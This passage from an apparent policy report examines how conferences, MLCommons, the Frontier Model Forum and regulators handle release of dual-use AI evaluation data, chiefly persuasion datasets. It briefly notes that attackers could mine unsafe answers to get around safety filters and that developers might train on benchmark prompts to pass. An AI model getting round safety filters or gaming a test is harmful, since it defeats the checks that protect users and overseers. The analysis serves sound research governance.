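The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language technology. Authors submit papers through a shared reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, and state on a checklist whether they discussed potential risks. The checklist's guidance mentions disinformation and dual use, and suggests gated release as one possible precaution.

| | NeurIPS evaluations and datasets track, 2026 | ACL conferences |
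|---|---|---|
| Answering "no" about risks | Typically not a reason for rejection | Acceptable with a justification |
| Leaving answers out | Possible rejection if a dataset's required fields are missing | Rejection without review if authors do so systematically |
| Publishing the data | Required for accepted papers, with narrow exceptions | Not required by the checklist |

ACL reviewers can even recommend that authors withhold all their materials. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* includes an example review of a system that could reveal people's sexual orientation or gender identity. The reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and concludes that the authors can at best promise not to release their model, data and code. A researcher with a sensitive persuasion dataset may therefore have more freedom to withhold it at an ACL conference than in the NeurIPS track.

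The same guidelines define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm outside the current norms of the field. If most researchers publish their persuasion data, one more release falls within those norms, however useful it might be to a propagandist. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) advises reviewers that a dataset about a sensitive subject such as misinformation does not automatically need an ethics review. This spares reviewers much unnecessary work, but they have to recognise the unusual dataset that does need review.

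### MLCommons and its safety benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, has explained its release decisions in more detail than most benchmark authors. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents 43,090 prompts that test whether chatbots give hazardous answers on subjects such as violence, fraud and weapons. MLCommons published all the prompts and the guidelines for judging answers, but not the models' answers.

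They withheld the answers because some might contain harmful information, such as the names of websites run by criminal hackers, and because skilled attackers could study unsafe answers to find ways around a model's safety filters.

The researchers left out specialist terms about each hazard to make the prompts safe to publish, although this made the test less effective. That approach would work less well for persuasion, because a model may learn to argue better even from harmless topics, such as library opening hours. Dalmiere and colleagues' small model, for example, shifted readers' views on topics outside its training data.

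Vidgen and colleagues expected later versions to be less open, mainly because developers might train on the prompts or tune their models to pass. They considered withholding a random portion of the prompts or certain types, delaying publication by, for example, six months, and retiring a version whose scores were no longer trustworthy. They also recognised that a hidden test could reduce trust and deprive other researchers of useful knowledge.

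Delaying publication might suit persuasion data better than information about weapons. Arguments written by an old model lose much of their training value once better models are available, whereas instructions for making a poison remain dangerous. But people's reactions to arguments may change slowly, so recorded changes of opinion could stay useful for longer than the arguments. Nobody has measured how quickly either loses value.

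MLCommons launched the successor, AILuminate, in December 2024. Developers can use a set of practice prompts, but MLCommons keeps a separate set hidden for official scores. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers, similarly recommends disclosing some prompts and hiding the rest.

The 2024 release also bars companies that publish their scores from training on the benchmark, and requires them to withdraw any result if they find that they did. MLCommons can publicly correct false claims, bar a company from using its trademarks or permanently ban the model from the benchmark. Like licences, these penalties may deter companies but not fraudsters, who have no score to advertise.

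### Three tiers for biological evaluations

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets out what evaluators should disclose after testing whether a model could help someone create a biological threat. The brief recommends sharing information more widely only when evaluators are highly confident that doing so is safe.

| Who receives the information | What they receive |
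|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, main findings, limitations and safe example tasks |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full descriptions of the threat, detailed methods and the techniques used to improve the model's performance |
| Only those responsible for protecting the model or the public | Specific weaknesses that someone could exploit, training data and private datasets |

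The categories are not fixed. If a result reveals a dangerous weakness, evaluators may have to withhold findings they would normally publish. They can share the details more widely after the developer fixes the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months. Some experts also want more openness when a developer says its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim.

Parts of this scheme would also work for persuasion research. Researchers can publish their methods and average results but keep large collections of rated conversations private.

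Other parts of the biological tiers don't fit persuasion well. An evaluator can make a biology question safer by removing the name of a virus, but a persuasive argument usually contains no single word that makes it dangerous. One rated argument is almost useless for training, while 50,000 rated conversations could produce a good reward model. Tiers for persuasion would therefore need to account for how many examples a release contains and whether readers can match each argument to its rating, neither of which the biological tiers limit.

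A general finding about persuasion can also be as useful as the data. In the British experiments, for example, telling a model to rely on facts and evidence worked about as well as choosing its replies with a reward model. Under the biological tiers, such a finding would normally be public. It should probably be public for persuasion too, since defenders need to know what makes models persuasive, and a propagandist could discover the same instruction by trying a few.

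The scheme also addresses a greater potential harm, since a single misuse of biology could kill a very large number of people. That helps to justify secrecy when evaluators are unsure. The measured effects of AI persuasion are mostly modest changes in opinion, and they fade. For most persuasion data, authors should therefore have a specific reason to expect harm before they withhold it.

Even in biology, the brief does not settle whether an author should publish a new benchmark. It tells evaluators to report results on public benchmarks in full and to protect private datasets. This advice applies only after someone has decided whether to make a benchmark public.

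### Official guidance and law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, and a separate document on benchmark evaluation. Both are voluntary. The misuse guidance is mainly for model developers, who can control who uses a model and watch for abuse, but people who publish a downloadable dataset cannot do either.

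The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies and others who provide AI models and systems. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary 2025 code of practice, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess. Model developers therefore have a legal reason to want good persuasion tests. These duties do not apply to a university group that publishes only a set of rated arguments, because it does not provide a model.

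The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, keeps some of its own methods secret. Vidgen and colleagues quote its explanation that details are "kept confidential to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts because of the institute's policy. Yet the institute helped to create Inspect Evals, the public collection that includes a version of the MakeMePay fraud game. Treating the game and the transcripts differently is sensible, because the game is much easier to rebuild.

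None of these official documents places a binding duty on benchmark authors to assess or limit misuse. Data protection law can still restrict the release of conversations with identifiable people, and universities, funders and ethics boards can set their own conditions. A conference can refuse a paper, but its rules bind only people who want to publish there, so anyone else can upload a benchmark to a public website without answering questions about misuse.

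### Criticisms of the current system

Authors assess the danger of their own work, which they have an interest in publishing, and they may know little about how propagandists or fraudsters operate. Defenders of the checklists could reply that nobody knows the data better, and that outside experts could not examine every submission. The ACL conferences have added some accountability. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that accepted papers would appear with their checklists, and warned that misleading answers can lead to rejection. Readers can now challenge a careless answer, although the data may already be public by then.

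Ethics review also varies widely between conferences, according to ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, a table the chairs fill in themselves.

| Conference | Papers flagged | Papers reviewed for ethics | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 4 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 (European conference) | 98 | 49 | 0 |

Ethics reviewers examined 14% of the flagged papers at ACL 2024 and 59% a year later. Some of this difference may come from careless flagging, since Alikhani and Prabhakaran found that most flags had no stated reason. Chairs may also have counted papers differently. The table does not count misuse cases separately from those about privacy, consent or the treatment of annotators, so it cannot show whether reviewers handle dual-use datasets consistently.

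Conferences have tried to make these judgements more uniform by giving reviewers worked examples and a written code. Their powers have also changed. According to ACL's *Ethics FAQ*, the ethics committee in 2021 could recommend rejection or accept a paper on condition that the authors fixed a problem, and it checked the final version. Such conditions suit dual-use data because authors can often solve the problem by removing a field or adding an access procedure. At ACL 2025, chairs recorded 36 conditional acceptances and 10 rejections.

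These rules burden small groups more than large institutions. A large university can run an application system for years and pay someone to answer requests. A small group that builds a benchmark for a neglected language may have to either publish it in full or submit to a conference that does not require full publication. Trusted networks create a similar problem for users, since a small fact-checking organisation may know nobody who can vouch for it.

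Some of the rules reduce this disadvantage. NeurIPS accepts gated access only if a large section of the public can apply, which prevents authors from sharing data solely with well-known laboratories. It also provides an online editor for the dataset information it requires. ACL tells ethics reviewers not to impose one country's laws on authors elsewhere, and gives the British minimum wage and American ethics boards as examples. None of this pays for a secure archive. A conference or public research funder could help more by running one application system for many sensitive datasets, so that small groups don't each have to build and maintain their own.
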